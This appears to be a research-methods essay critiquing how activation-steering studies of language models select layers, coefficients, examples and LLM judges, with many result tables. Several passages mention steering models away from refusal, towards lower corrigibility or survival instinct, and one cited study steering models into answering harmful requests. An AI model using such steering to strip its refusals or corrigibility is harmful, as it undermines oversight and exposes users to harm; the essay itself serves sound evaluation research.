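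The table gives these numbers for two overlapping sets of continuations: the quarter with the weakest original preference and the three quarters with the weakest. Pres and colleagues used the published CAA vectors for layer 13 with a coefficient of 2.

| Steering | Weakest quarter: rise in wanted text | Weakest quarter: fall in unwanted text | Weakest three quarters: rise in wanted text | Weakest three quarters: fall in unwanted text |
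|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-Time Intervention, truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| CAA, away from hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| CAA, towards hallucination | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| CAA, towards corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.003 |
| CAA, towards short-term thinking | −0.02 | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.05 |

The corrigibility result is the most striking because corrigibility was one of CAA's clear successes on multiple-choice questions. Here, steering made the corrigible answers slightly less likely and, over the larger set, hardly affected the uncorrigible ones. The vector for short-term thinking made both kinds of answer less likely, though the unwanted kind fell further. Inference-Time Intervention was the only method that clearly improved both numbers, which fits how carefully Li and colleagues evaluated it.

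These results support the claim that multiple-choice scores overstated CAA's effect on ordinary text, but they don't show by how much. Fifty prompts is a small set, and the table of results gives no measure of spread. The scale depends heavily on two extreme continuations. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's sentences may differ from what Llama 2 would write, so the method may miss changes in the answers a user would get.

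### Choosing which models and behaviours to show

Researchers who score every prompt can still be selective by reporting only the models or behaviours where steering works. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) re-tested three methods originally tested on only a few models.

One of them, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the model's next-token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier layer. Its inventors had reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues tested it on ten models. On the simplest TruthfulQA measure, the share of questions where the model prefers the one correct answer, DoLa raised the score of Llama 7B from 0.26 to 0.32 and that of Pythia 6.9B from 0.23 to 0.26. It left the scores of five models unchanged and lowered those of the other three. Results for Llama 7B alone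 could therefore be misleading, even if they included every question.

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, compress worked examples of a task into a vector. The vector is meant to let the model do the task, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word, without examples in its prompt. Da Silva and colleagues tested both methods on 11 tasks and up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They compared each model's accuracy using the vector with its accuracy when the prompt contains five examples. The table shows the share of model–task combinations that reached a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

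| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are favorable because they use the best layer for each combination. Even so, with the best method, a quarter of the combinations never reached half of the five-example accuracy.

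None of this is direct evidence about CAA, for which Tan and colleagues found much more agreement between models. The datasets that were easy to steer in Llama 2 were mostly easy to steer in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order. But they compared only a few models, and the correlation measures how similarly the datasets were ordered, not the size of the effects. It seems reasonable to expect CAA to be somewhat consistent across models, but not to assume the same of a new method.

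For behaviours, the best recent evidence comes from Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They built vectors for 36 writing preferences, from emojis to rhyme, and applied them to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. An LLM judge scored the models' free-form text from 0 to 100 for the target style and for coherence. For each vector, they chose the layer and coefficient that gave the highest style score with an average coherence of at least 75 on five questions.

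The ten most effective vectors in both models included those for bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, capitals for emphasis, and formal and informal tone. The ten least effective in both included those for rhyme, screenplay format, conditional expressions, tweet style, question-and-answer structure and third-person narration. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for styles that models already use and that affect the whole text, and worst for unusual styles that matter only in certain places, such as the ends of lines. When steering failed, Qwen tended to become incoherent, while Llama tended not to show the style.

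A paper that demonstrated steering with bullet points and a formal tone would thus give readers a very different impression from one that used rhymes and screenplays. These are also best-case results, because Subbiah and colleagues had used the same judge and type of question for tuning.

Combining two vectors lowered the average style score by 16 to 40 points, depending on the model and the way of combining them. With four, most combinations showed little or none of the requested styles. Two vectors that work separately, such as one for formality and one for brevity, may therefore not work together.

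### Do positive averages answer the objection?

In defence of steering, the average effect is usually positive, even in studies that criticise it. It was positive for all seven of Braun and colleagues' prompt types. Vectors that work on the data they come from also tend to work on other data. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans". Steerability with and without such changes had a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen.

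Both points are correct, and they show that steering vectors do more than add noise. If the goal is to shift the overall mix of a model's outputs, for instance to produce more sycophantic text for an experiment, the average effect may be all that matters.

But neither point is strong evidence about individual prompts. In Braun and colleagues' data, an average can be positive even when a third of the questions move the wrong way. The correlation means behaviours keep roughly the same order, so a vector that fails on half the questions in one setting will probably also do badly in the other. Tan and colleagues found that the variation between questions also carried over to some extent. On average, steering was weaker after the prompt changed, particularly in Qwen. It also transferred less well when the change altered the unsteered model's behaviour more, though this relationship was weak. That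 is a drawback because people mostly want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't otherwise do.

Adding a sentence to a multiple-choice prompt is also a mild test. Subbiah and colleagues moved their vectors from short questions to writing summaries and emails, and many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries. Second-person narration and headers transferred badly in both models, while tweet style became stronger. Some of these changes may come from the scoring, because a different judge model rated the summaries and emails on a different scale. Even so, the result makes it hard to rely on the reassuring correlations for realistic tasks.

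*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts showed no meaningful shift at standard strengths. Raising the coefficient to 8 almost always changed the difference between the answer scores, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic.

A better objection to the per-question data is that it mostly comes from multiple-choice tests on a 2023 model. Free text has no answer letters, so the letter bias can't arise in the same form, and the share of prompts on which steering backfires could be well below a third. It could also be higher than a third, since free text offers more ways to fail. Pres and colleagues and Subbiah and colleagues show that results on free text are uneven too, but they report averages rather than the share of prompts that got worse. Newer work hasn't necessarily filled this gap. *Signatures of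 Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses Tan and colleagues' slope, but fits it to the average over the test set, which removes the variation between prompts that made the original study informative.

### What a fair set of examples looks like

Printed examples are still useful, because readers can't tell from a score what steered text is like. The simplest way to make the examples fair is to draw prompts at random from the test set, with a published random seed, and print every output. Ten prompts are usually enough to reveal a serious problem. If steering backfires on a third of prompts, the chance that ten random ones include no failure is (2/3)¹⁰, or under 2 per cent. If it backfires on a tenth, the chance is about 35 per cent, so a paper should also report a count of failures over the full set.

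Each prompt should appear at every coefficient in the sweep, including zero, which the dessert example in the CAA paper left out. The answers at high coefficients show whether the text becomes incoherent just beyond the chosen strength. If the model samples randomly, each setting needs several completions, or the authors should fix the number in advance and print them all. Otherwise, whether the model happens to sample "latter" or "immediate" could decide whether readers see a success or a failure.

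Authors can also show an especially clear success if they label it as chosen and say how many outputs they looked through. It is more informative next to the worst failure from the same set. Prompting or any other rival method should get the same random prompts. Ten prompts at five coefficients, with one completion each, make 50 outputs per behaviour, which fit easily in an appendix.

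## Choosing the layer and coefficient after seeing the results

Researchers can score every prompt and still overstate their result if they choose which layer and coefficient to report using the same questions that produce the published score. Part of that score is then luck, and how much depends mainly on how many settings they try and how many questions they use.

### How much luck a search can add

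An invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose steering does nothing useful, so the model's true accuracy is 50 per cent at every layer and coefficient, just as it is without steering. A researcher tests 100 settings on 50 questions. Each score has a standard error of

SE = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.071

or 7.1 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the best of k settings will beat the true accuracy by about

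SE × cₖ

where cₖ is the average size of the largest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100, so the best of these 100 useless settings will look about 18 points better than the baseline.

| Independent settings | Questions | Standard error (points) | Apparent gain of the best setting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 7.1 | about 18 |
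| 100 | 500 | 2.2 | about 5.6 |
| 10 | 50 | 7.1 | about 11 |

Using ten times as many questions therefore helps more than trying a tenth as many settings. The last row matters because neighbouring settings in a real sweep give similar scores, so 100 of them may be no more likely to produce a high score by chance than 10 independent ones.

The example also assumes that every setting randomizes all of the model's answers. A vector with a weak effect leaves most answers unchanged, so its score can't differ much from the unsteered score. If each setting switches only one answer in ten between right and wrong, the best of 100 settings will look about 11 points better on 50 questions, instead of 18.

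When steering has real effects, luck makes up a smaller share of the best setting's apparent gain. Suppose the true effects of the 100 settings vary around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best setting will appear to gain about 31 points on 50 questions, of which about 10 are luck, and about 26 points on 500 questions, of which about 1 is luck.

The CAA paper used the same 350 questions (50 for each of seven behaviours) to choose a layer and to report its scores. If it had 10 effectively independent layers to choose from, the same arithmetic gives a rough upper limit of about 4 points on how much luck raised the average score. The actual effect is probably smaller, because the paper's scores are probabilities, which vary less than right-or-wrong answers.

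Choosing the layer and coefficient on one set of questions and scoring them on another removes the bias, however many settings the researcher tried. The score is still noisy, with a standard error of about 7 points on 50 new questions, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

### A search with a frozen result

Raj tested how well CAA's results hold up under this separation. The study covers Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and the seven behaviours from the CAA paper: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward and coordination with other AI systems.

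Raj first tries every layer with coefficients of 1 and −1 on the validation questions and finds the layer where the two results differ most. Raj then tests that layer and its neighbours, nine layers in all, with coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, and keeps the layer with the largest combined gain in the two directions. For a model with 32 layers, the search covers 118 different settings per behaviour, slightly more than in the invented example.

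With the layer fixed, Raj chooses a coefficient for each direction subject to a limit on lost capability. The limit applies to three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text). For each one, Raj computes a 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in accuracy and takes its lower end, L, as a pessimistic estimate. A coefficient is allowed if

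min(L_MMLU, L_ARC, L_HellaSwag) ≥ −ε

where the budget ε is 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Among the allowed coefficients, Raj takes the one with the largest behavioural gain. If none helps, the coefficient is zero and the model stays unsteered.

Raj then freezes the layer and coefficient and tests them on new behavioural questions and new benchmark questions. A result passes only if the confidence interval for the behavioural gain lies above zero and all three benchmarks stay within the budget again.

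Across the 109 different nonzero operating points, the average behavioural gain barely shrank, from 0.125 on the validation questions to 0.124 on the test questions. Points with large gains on one set also tended to have large gains on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.945. Individual gains changed by 0.019 on average, about 15 per cent of the typical gain, but the increases nearly offset the decreases.

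Several features of the study probably explain why luck added so little. Steering worked only in a narrow band of layers, so the real differences between layers were large compared with the noise. The score averages probabilities instead of counting right answers. The same layer had to serve both directions, and each direction had only four nonzero coefficients to choose from. Most validation sets also had more than 50 questions, from 68 for corrigibility to 300 for sycophancy and hallucination.

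Raj's search also supports Panickssery and colleagues' choice of layer 13 in the CAA paper, which was probably not luck. On separate validation questions, the search selected layer 13 for five of the seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, and layers 11 and 12 for the other two.

The validation and test questions came from the same datasets, so these results don't imply that steering would work equally well on other kinds of question. Raj checked this for sycophancy by building vectors from questions about language research and testing them on political questions, and the reverse. The effect went in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, but the confidence interval excluded zero in only 9. In the nine cases with a clear gain on the original kind of question, a median of 46.5 per cent of the gain carried over. These results may slightly overstate the transfer, because the validation data used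 to choose the layer and coefficient included both kinds of question.

The controls were strict too. A random vector can disturb the model less than a CAA vector of the same length, so Raj also adjusted some random vectors until they changed the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts about as much as the CAA vector did. Their average effect on the target behaviour was still close to zero. CAA's advantage was less consistent against vectors built from shuffled labels. Raj drew 20 of these at each operating point, and CAA's gain exceeded the 97.5th percentile of their gains at about 73 per cent of points overall but only 53 per cent in Llama 3.1.

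Smaller checks in other papers also suggest that real effects remain when settings are chosen without using the test results. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), which compares vectors built from different parts of a text, repeated its main comparison on five random splits, choosing the layers and coefficient on validation questions each time. Taking activations from the last prompt token, instead of averaging over the answer, raised steering success on the test questions by 0.198 in Llama and 0.287 in Qwen, and both confidence intervals excluded zero.

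### Why the capability results were more fragile

The capability results held up much less well. The four models, seven behaviours and two directions make 56 combinations at each budget.

| Capability budget | Left unsteered | Steered | Survived both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32 | 24 | 9 (37.5% of those steered) |
| 3 points | 1 | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 0 | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 steered combinations still had a clear behavioural gain, but only nine stayed within the budget on new benchmark questions. Raj left the other 32 combinations unsteered, so only nine of 56 gave a usable result. At the 3-point budget, 55 combinations were steered, of which 48 passed the behavioural test and 44 passed the capability test. Four of Mistral's five steered combinations gave a usable result at 1 point, while none of Llama 2's three did. At 3 points, Mistral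 had the lowest rate of usable results, with eight of 14.

Luck in selection is again part of the explanation. Stronger steering usually gives a larger behavioural gain, so the rule tends to pick the strongest coefficient that still passes the benchmarks. Some of these coefficients pass the first set of benchmark questions only by chance, and then fail on the second.

Sample size is also part of the explanation. If steering switched 5 per cent of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark between right and wrong, with no net loss, the lower end of the confidence interval would typically lie about 1.1 points below zero. This harmless setting would usually break a 1-point budget but easily meet a 3-point one. Raj acknowledges that the low survival rate at 1 point may reflect such cautious bounds as well as actual losses. Nine out of 24 is therefore a poor estimate of how often steering lowers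 accuracy by more than a point.

Passing the three benchmarks was also weak evidence that other abilities were intact. Raj tested the operating points chosen under the 3-point budget on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. GSM8K accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average. Each condition had only 64 questions, so the loss was clear in just 14 of 56 individual cases, but the average over all of them is stronger evidence. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose by 6.63 per cent on average, with the largest increases where the steering was strongest relative to the activations.

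The free-text tests used 24 prompts per behaviour and had gone well for sycophancy but not for hallucination. In the refusal tests, steering away from refusal lowered the average score from 2.62 to 2.25 on the scale from 0 to 4, but steering towards it also lowered the score slightly, to 2.51.

When Raj steered Llama 3.1 away from refusal, its answers to seven of 24 prompts were still unfinished after 4,096 tokens. The same happened on five of 24 prompts when Raj steered it towards hallucination. Raj discloses removing these prompts from every condition before scoring, which keeps the comparison balanced but leaves some of the worst failures out of the averages. All four models have 7 to 8 billion parameters and CAA is the only method tested, so it is unclear how far the results apply to larger models or other methods.

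### Searching fewer settings

Researchers can also limit the role of luck by narrowing the search before they look at any steered output. Hundia and colleagues tested whether d′, the measure of separation that Braun and colleagues had used to predict which behaviours would steer well, can also pick the layer. Computing d′ at every layer takes no extra runs of the model, because the activations were already collected to build the vectors.

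The experiments covered five behaviours in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. A full sweep of layers and coefficients takes 110 runs per behaviour. Testing only the layer with the highest d′ takes five runs, one for each coefficient, and recovered a median of 83 per cent of the full sweep's accuracy gain on multiple-choice questions. Testing the three layers with the highest d′ takes 15 runs and recovered 97 per cent.

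Trying fewer settings greatly reduces computing time, but it has a smaller effect on the apparent improvement due to chance. By the formula used earlier, the best of 110 useless settings would look about 18 points better on 50 questions, the best of 15 about 12 points better, and the best of five about 8. Even a shorter search therefore needs separate test questions.

The median also doesn't show how poor some results were. For hallucination in Gemma, the top three layers raised accuracy from 0.32 to 0.76, while the full sweep reached 0.96. For sycophancy in Llama, the top three layers lowered accuracy from 0.86 to 0.82, while the full sweep raised it to 0.88. The gap between 0.82 and 0.88 is only three of the 50 test questions, so it could easily be noise.

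On free text, how well d′ worked depended on how the researchers built the vector. When they averaged activations over the whole response, the top three layers recovered a median of 100 per cent of the gain. When they used only the last token, the top three recovered 90 per cent, but the top layer alone recovered 33 per cent. Llama's survival instinct was an exception even with averaging, as the top three layers scored 0.50, compared with 0.76 for the full sweep.

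Hundia and colleagues say they made every choice on validation data and report every score on test data. Yet across the 60 comparisons in their tables, the full sweep scored higher on the test data than the top three layers 34 times, tied 26 times and never scored lower. This is puzzling because seven of the 34 differences are 0.02 or smaller, and chance would normally reverse some differences that small. It may be a coincidence, but the released code is worth checking to see whether test scores influenced the choice of layer. If they did, the gains from both searches are somewhat inflated, and the 97 per cent figure compares two inflated gains.

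### What counts as the best setting

Researchers can use held-out questions to measure how well the chosen setting works, but they still need a rule for choosing it. A strong coefficient may produce more of the behaviour but worse text, and different rules balance the two differently. The next table uses made-up numbers for two steering methods.

| Setting | Behaviour (0–100) | Coherence (0–100) | Accuracy lost (points) |
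|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 20 | 95 | 0 |
| Method A, weak | 40 | 92 | 0.5 |
| Method A, strong | 90 | 55 | 8 |
| Method B, weak | 50 | 85 | 3 |
| Method B, strong | 70 | 80 | 5 |

Method A wins by 90 to 70 if the rule is to pick the largest effect. Method B wins by 75 to 68 on a combined score such as the harmonic mean of behaviour and coherence. B also wins when both methods are compared at a coherence of 80, where its behaviour score is 70 and interpolating between A's settings gives 56. If capability may drop by at most 1 point, A wins, because B has to stay unsteered. If the limit is 5 points, B wins. None of these results depends on luck, and an author could defend each rule.

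#### Largest effect

In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered models along eight personality dimensions and scored them with a questionnaire. For each dimension, they searched for the layer and coefficients that gave the widest gap between the highest and lowest scores, then reported that gap as the effect. For a 32-layer model, their first scan alone can cover 448 settings per dimension. They dropped settings where the model completed less than 80 per cent of the questionnaires, which excludes settings that break the model completely but not those that do milder damage.

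The range is a particularly generous measure because it can't be negative, and random variation alone produces some distance between the highest and lowest of many scores. The largest ranges, about 50 points on a scale of 100, are too wide to be luck, but the smallest, such as 9.6 points, are harder to interpret. For introverted intuition in Llama, the range was 19 points, but almost all of it lay below the unsteered score of 88.7. The highest score was 89.6, and it came from a negative coefficient.

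Researchers can choose the setting with the largest effect without tuning on their test data. *AmbiSteer* (2026) steers models that read images and text towards asking for clarification or listing several possible answers. It used separate development sets to choose the layers and coefficients that most changed how often the models did this. This keeps a setting that did well by chance during selection from inflating the test results, but the chosen setting may still produce worse text than one with a slightly smaller effect.

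*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering and sycophancy, uses a more careful version. It compares each vector with ten random vectors at the same coefficient, and chooses the coefficient where the steered score is furthest from the random average in the intended direction. This discounts effects that any disturbance would cause. The study flags settings that break the model, but doesn't use those flags when choosing the coefficient. It also warns that tuning on test data would inflate the results, but only 85 to 88 per cent of its test questions were new, because it combined several random splits. A leak of that size probably matters little with only eight nonzero coefficients to choose from.

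#### Combined score

A combined score penalises damage directly. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, rates how strongly a text shows the target concept, how fluent it is and how well it answers the prompt, each from 0 to 2. It combines the three ratings with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. A setting therefore scores badly if its answers are full of the concept but don't address the question.

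Combining the ratings can still hide a tradeoff that some users wouldn't want. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) introduced a steering method that learns to imitate how a prompt changes a model's activations, with a different strength at each token. On AxBench's smaller model, their best version scored 0.871, compared with 0.731 for prompting. Looking at the three ratings separately, they found that it expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did but answered the prompt noticeably less well. Prompting could come out ahead if the score gave more weight to relevance.

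#### Equal coherence

Heyman and Vandeputte used another rule to compare methods on three personality traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. They adjusted each method's coefficient until its text reached a chosen level of coherence, rated from 0 to 100 by GPT-4.1-mini, and compared how strongly the text showed the trait. They searched by repeatedly halving the range of possible coefficients. If no tested coefficient gave exactly the chosen coherence, they interpolated between the two nearest results, so a reported score may be an estimate for a coefficient they never tested.

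They did this at a coherence of 80 and at the average coherence of text from a prompted model. The table gives trait scores for three methods that steer one layer while the model writes its response. "Mean difference" is a fixed vector built much like CAA's, "trained vector" is a fixed vector optimised to make suitable responses more likely, and "prompt imitation" is a single-layer version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method.

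| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, coherence 80 | Llama 3.1 8B, prompting's coherence | Qwen2.5 7B, coherence 80 | Qwen2.5 7B, prompting's coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 49.8 | 30.2 | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector | 87.7 | 42.9 | 70.9 | 52.3 |
| Prompt imitation | 99.1 | 76.5 | 87.2 | 61.5 |
| Prompting | – | 95.7 | – | 71.6 |

In Qwen, the mean difference beats the trained vector at a coherence of 80 but loses by 17.5 points at the stricter level. The comparison with prompting changes even more. At a coherence of 80, steering by prompt imitation scores higher than prompting in both models, but the prompted text is more coherent than 80. When the steered text has to be as coherent as the prompted text, prompting wins by about 19 points in Llama and 10 in Qwen. Some of Heyman and Vandeputte's methods that steer every layer beat prompting at equal coherence, so the stricter rule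 doesn't simply favour prompting.

They don't mention a separate set of questions for the coefficient search. Tuning on the evaluation questions would matter less here than under the largest-effect rule, because they choose the coefficient to reach a level of coherence rather than a high trait score. The main weakness is that everything depends on the coherence rating. Under the judge's instructions, a completely incorrect answer can still score 100, so two methods with equal coherence may differ greatly in how often they get facts wrong.

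A coherence requirement can also change which layer is chosen. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compared candidate layers using 20 held-out prompts per trait. In Qwen, layer 14 had a slightly higher steering score than layer 16 (0.589 against 0.561), but its text was less coherent (90.4 against 93.2 per cent). Choosing the layer with the largest effect would therefore favour layer 14, unless the researchers required at least 92 per cent coherence, which would favour layer 16. The differences are small enough that neither choice is clearly right.

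#### Capability budget

Raj's rule is one kind of capability budget, but others set the limit differently. *LocUS* (2026) allows a coefficient if perplexity on Wikipedia text no more than doubles and MMLU accuracy stays at or above 99 per cent of its unsteered value. It then chooses the allowed coefficient with the best validation result and reports that coefficient's score on test data. This budget allows very little loss of multiple-choice accuracy but a large loss in language modelling. It also uses measured accuracy rather than a pessimistic estimate, so a coefficient whose true loss is slightly too large can pass because of sampling error. The validation half of MMLU has about 7,000 questions, which keeps that error small.

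*SteeringSafety* (2025) limits how much steering changes the model on ordinary instructions. It measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. It discards any setting with a divergence above 0.1 and picks the remaining setting with the best validation score. The divergence check takes little compute and doesn't depend on any particular benchmark, but it doesn't distinguish harmless changes of wording from harmful changes of fact.

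A method can therefore win under one budget and lose under another, depending on what it damages. In Raj's results, the benchmark closest to the limit was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and often HellaSwag for the other three models, so leaving out either one would have allowed stronger steering in some models than in others. Raj also chose the layer by behavioural gain alone and considered capability afterwards, so another layer might have offered a slightly smaller gain with much less damage to capability.

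Sometimes no setting meets both requirements. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an informal attempt to make Google's Gemma 3 models say that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The post measures capability with only five coding questions and uses a very simple vector, so it is weak evidence about large models in general. But it illustrates a case where the largest-effect rule would select a setting that breaks the model, while a capability budget would correctly lead to no steering.

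#### Giving each method the same chance

A sensible rule for choosing the layer or coefficient still makes a comparison unfair if authors apply it only to their own method. *Selective Steering* (2026) rotates activations by an angle, which takes the place of the coefficient, and steers only at layers where the two kinds of training example point in opposite directions. The paper compares this choice of layers with alternatives such as a random half of the layers, but tests them all at the angle that made its own choice most effective at getting the model to answer harmful requests.

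The comparison uses a single angle, but each set of layers may work best at a different one. Steering all layers, for instance, may need a smaller angle than steering half of them. The comparison can therefore show that the paper's layers do better at that angle, but not that they would still do better if each set were steered at its own best angle. A fairer test would try the same number of angles for each set of layers on validation data, use the same rule to pick one angle per set, and compare the results on new prompts.

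## How well LLM judges agree with people on steered text

Choosing layers and coefficients fairly doesn't help if the scores are wrong. Most scores for open-ended text come from an LLM judge, and steered text is unusually hard to judge because it can go off topic, repeat itself or stop making sense while still containing the words the experimenter hoped to see. A judge that rewards those words will make steering look better than it is, and a larger test set won't correct the error.

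### How a judge is set up

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, built the judge behind the benchmark's three ratings, and several later papers reuse it. They give the steered model an ordinary instruction, let it write up to 128 tokens, and ask GPT-4o-mini to rate the text in three separate prompts:

- The concept score measures how well the text incorporates the target concept, regardless of grammar or logic.
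- The relevance score measures whether the text is on the same topic as the instruction, regardless of grammar, coherence or informativeness.
- The fluency score measures how naturally the text reads, regardless of relevance or completeness.

Each score is 0, 1 or 2. A concept score of 0 means the concept is absent, 1 means it is present but minimal or awkward, and 2 means it is fully and naturally included. The judge writes a short explanation before giving each score.

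Wu and colleagues arrived at this design by trial and error. When they asked for a single overall rating, the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. They added the fluency score because a model could otherwise score well by producing fragments related to the concept and the instruction. Asking the judge for an explanation before the score also worked much better than asking for a number alone. They give no figures for these comparisons, but they do show that the wording and format of the prompt can change the result.

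None of the three scores measures whether the text is true. In one printed example, the researchers steered a model towards positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences, then asked it to explain natural selection. The model called natural selection a resounding success and praised the attendees. The judge gave this answer 1 for concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency. Those scores are reasonable under the rubric, but the answer is useless as an explanation of evolution.

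Researchers can also show the judge two answers and ask which has more of the target quality. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) did this in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, where they steered models to emphasise one of four values, such as social justice, in answers about climate change. Their judge, DeepSeek-Chat, compared a steered answer with an unsteered one three times, with the order randomised, and they used the majority verdict. They chose comparisons because absolute ratings of the same data barely reflected such small shifts in emphasis (R² below 0.03).

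They also asked the judge about the three values they weren't steering towards. With their best method, the steered answer won about 57 per cent of comparisons on the target value and 43 per cent on the others, for a net effect of 14 percentage points. Subtracting is a useful safeguard because if the judge simply preferred steered text, both percentages would rise and the difference would stay about the same. However, a win doesn't show how large the change is or whether either answer is good.

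### Combining the three scores

AxBench combines concept (C), relevance (R) and fluency (F) with a harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/R + 1/F)

If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero. The table compares this with an ordinary average.

| Text | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good on every count | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
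| Good answer that barely mentions the concept | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Fluent, but weak on concept and relevance | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| Full of the concept and on topic, but unreadable | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |

An ordinary average gives the unreadable text and the fluent but weakly steered text the same score. The harmonic mean separates them, which matters most at high steering coefficients.

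The harmonic mean protects against broken text only if the judge reliably recognises it as broken, because the overall score depends heavily on whether the judge gives a 0 or a 1. If concept and relevance are both 2, raising fluency from 0 to 1 lifts the overall score from 0 to 1.5, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds only another 0.5. Suppose every output from some method deserves 2 for concept, 2 for relevance and 0 for fluency, but the judge mistakenly gives one in ten of them a 1 for fluency. The method will then average 0.15 instead of 0, which is higher than the averages of four of the eight steering methods that Wu and colleagues tested.

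The order of averaging also affects the overall score. Suppose a method's outputs are all fluent, but half show the concept and ignore the instruction, while the other half follow the instruction and leave out the concept. The harmonic mean of each output's scores is 0. If researchers instead average each score over all outputs first, they get 1 for concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency, and the harmonic mean of those averages is 1.2, even though no output succeeded at both concept and relevance.

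Wu and colleagues combine the three scores for each output and then average the results. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reuse these scores in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* and follow the same order. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026), which introduces a steering method that modifies a model's attention layers, appears to average each score first and then combine the averages. For Llama 3.2 3B, it reports averages of 1.65, 1.75 and 1.49 and a combined score of 1.62, which is the harmonic mean of the three averages. Other rows of its table follow the same pattern. Averaging first never gives a lower result than combining the scores output by output, and usually gives a higher one.

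This makes their scores hard to compare with those in other papers, though it doesn't necessarily favour their method over the baseline, since they treat both the same way. Prompting scores 1.05 on Gemma-2-2B in their table, but about 0.70 and 0.73 in the two tests of that model by Wu and colleagues. The order of averaging could explain part of this gap, but the two papers may also differ in other ways.

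Jafari and colleagues also use PersonalityBench, which takes the arithmetic mean of a personality score and a fluency score. Fluency is 4.99 or 5.00 for every model and method in their table, so including it mainly halves the differences in the personality score. The combined scores all lie between 4.92 and 4.98, which makes it hard to tell a good method from a very good one.

### How a judge's errors can favour steering

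The errors that matter are those that affect steered text more than the text it competes with.

#### Credit for a mere mention

AxBench's rubric gives 1 for a minimal or awkward mention of the concept. If the rest of the answer is fluent and relevant, it scores 1.5 out of 2 overall. That seems fair if the goal is to make a model mention bridges, but too generous if the goal is to make it honest.

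To test how well the judge recognises concepts, Wu and colleagues also gave it texts they had labelled as containing a concept or not. They report an average AUROC of 0.93 over four sets of concepts, where 0.5 would be guessing and 1 would be perfect. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, counting ties as half. Some of the texts without the concept used a related word in a different sense, as when "bank" refers to a river instead of finance, so the judge does more than look for keywords.

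However, that test used ordinary text, and GPT-4o-mini itself had written the examples containing the concept. It doesn't show how the judge treats a forced mention of the concept in steered text.

#### Broken text counted as success

Wu and colleagues print an output from a model strongly steered toward positive sentiment. It is a jumble of short words, with "good time" and "happy" somewhere in the middle. The judge gave it 1 for concept and 0 for both relevance and fluency. The harmonic mean of these scores is 0, but a paper that reported only the concept score would count the output as a partial success. This example shows that a judge can give concept credit to incoherent text, but not how often that happens.

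In another output, a steered model asked about natural selection wrote about sunshine, laughter and a picnic. Wu and colleagues present this as fluent but irrelevant text, yet the ratings below it are 0 for concept and 2 for relevance, nearly the opposite of what it deserves. The example just before it has the same three ratings, so this could be a copying error in the paper rather than a mistake by the judge.

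#### The same model as writer and judge

In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples that contain the concept and later scored the steered outputs. The examples without the concept came from the model to be steered. The two sets therefore differ in authorship as well as concept, so a vector built from their difference may partly make the model write like GPT-4o-mini. If GPT-4o-mini gives higher scores to text that resembles its own, this will raise the steered outputs' scores.

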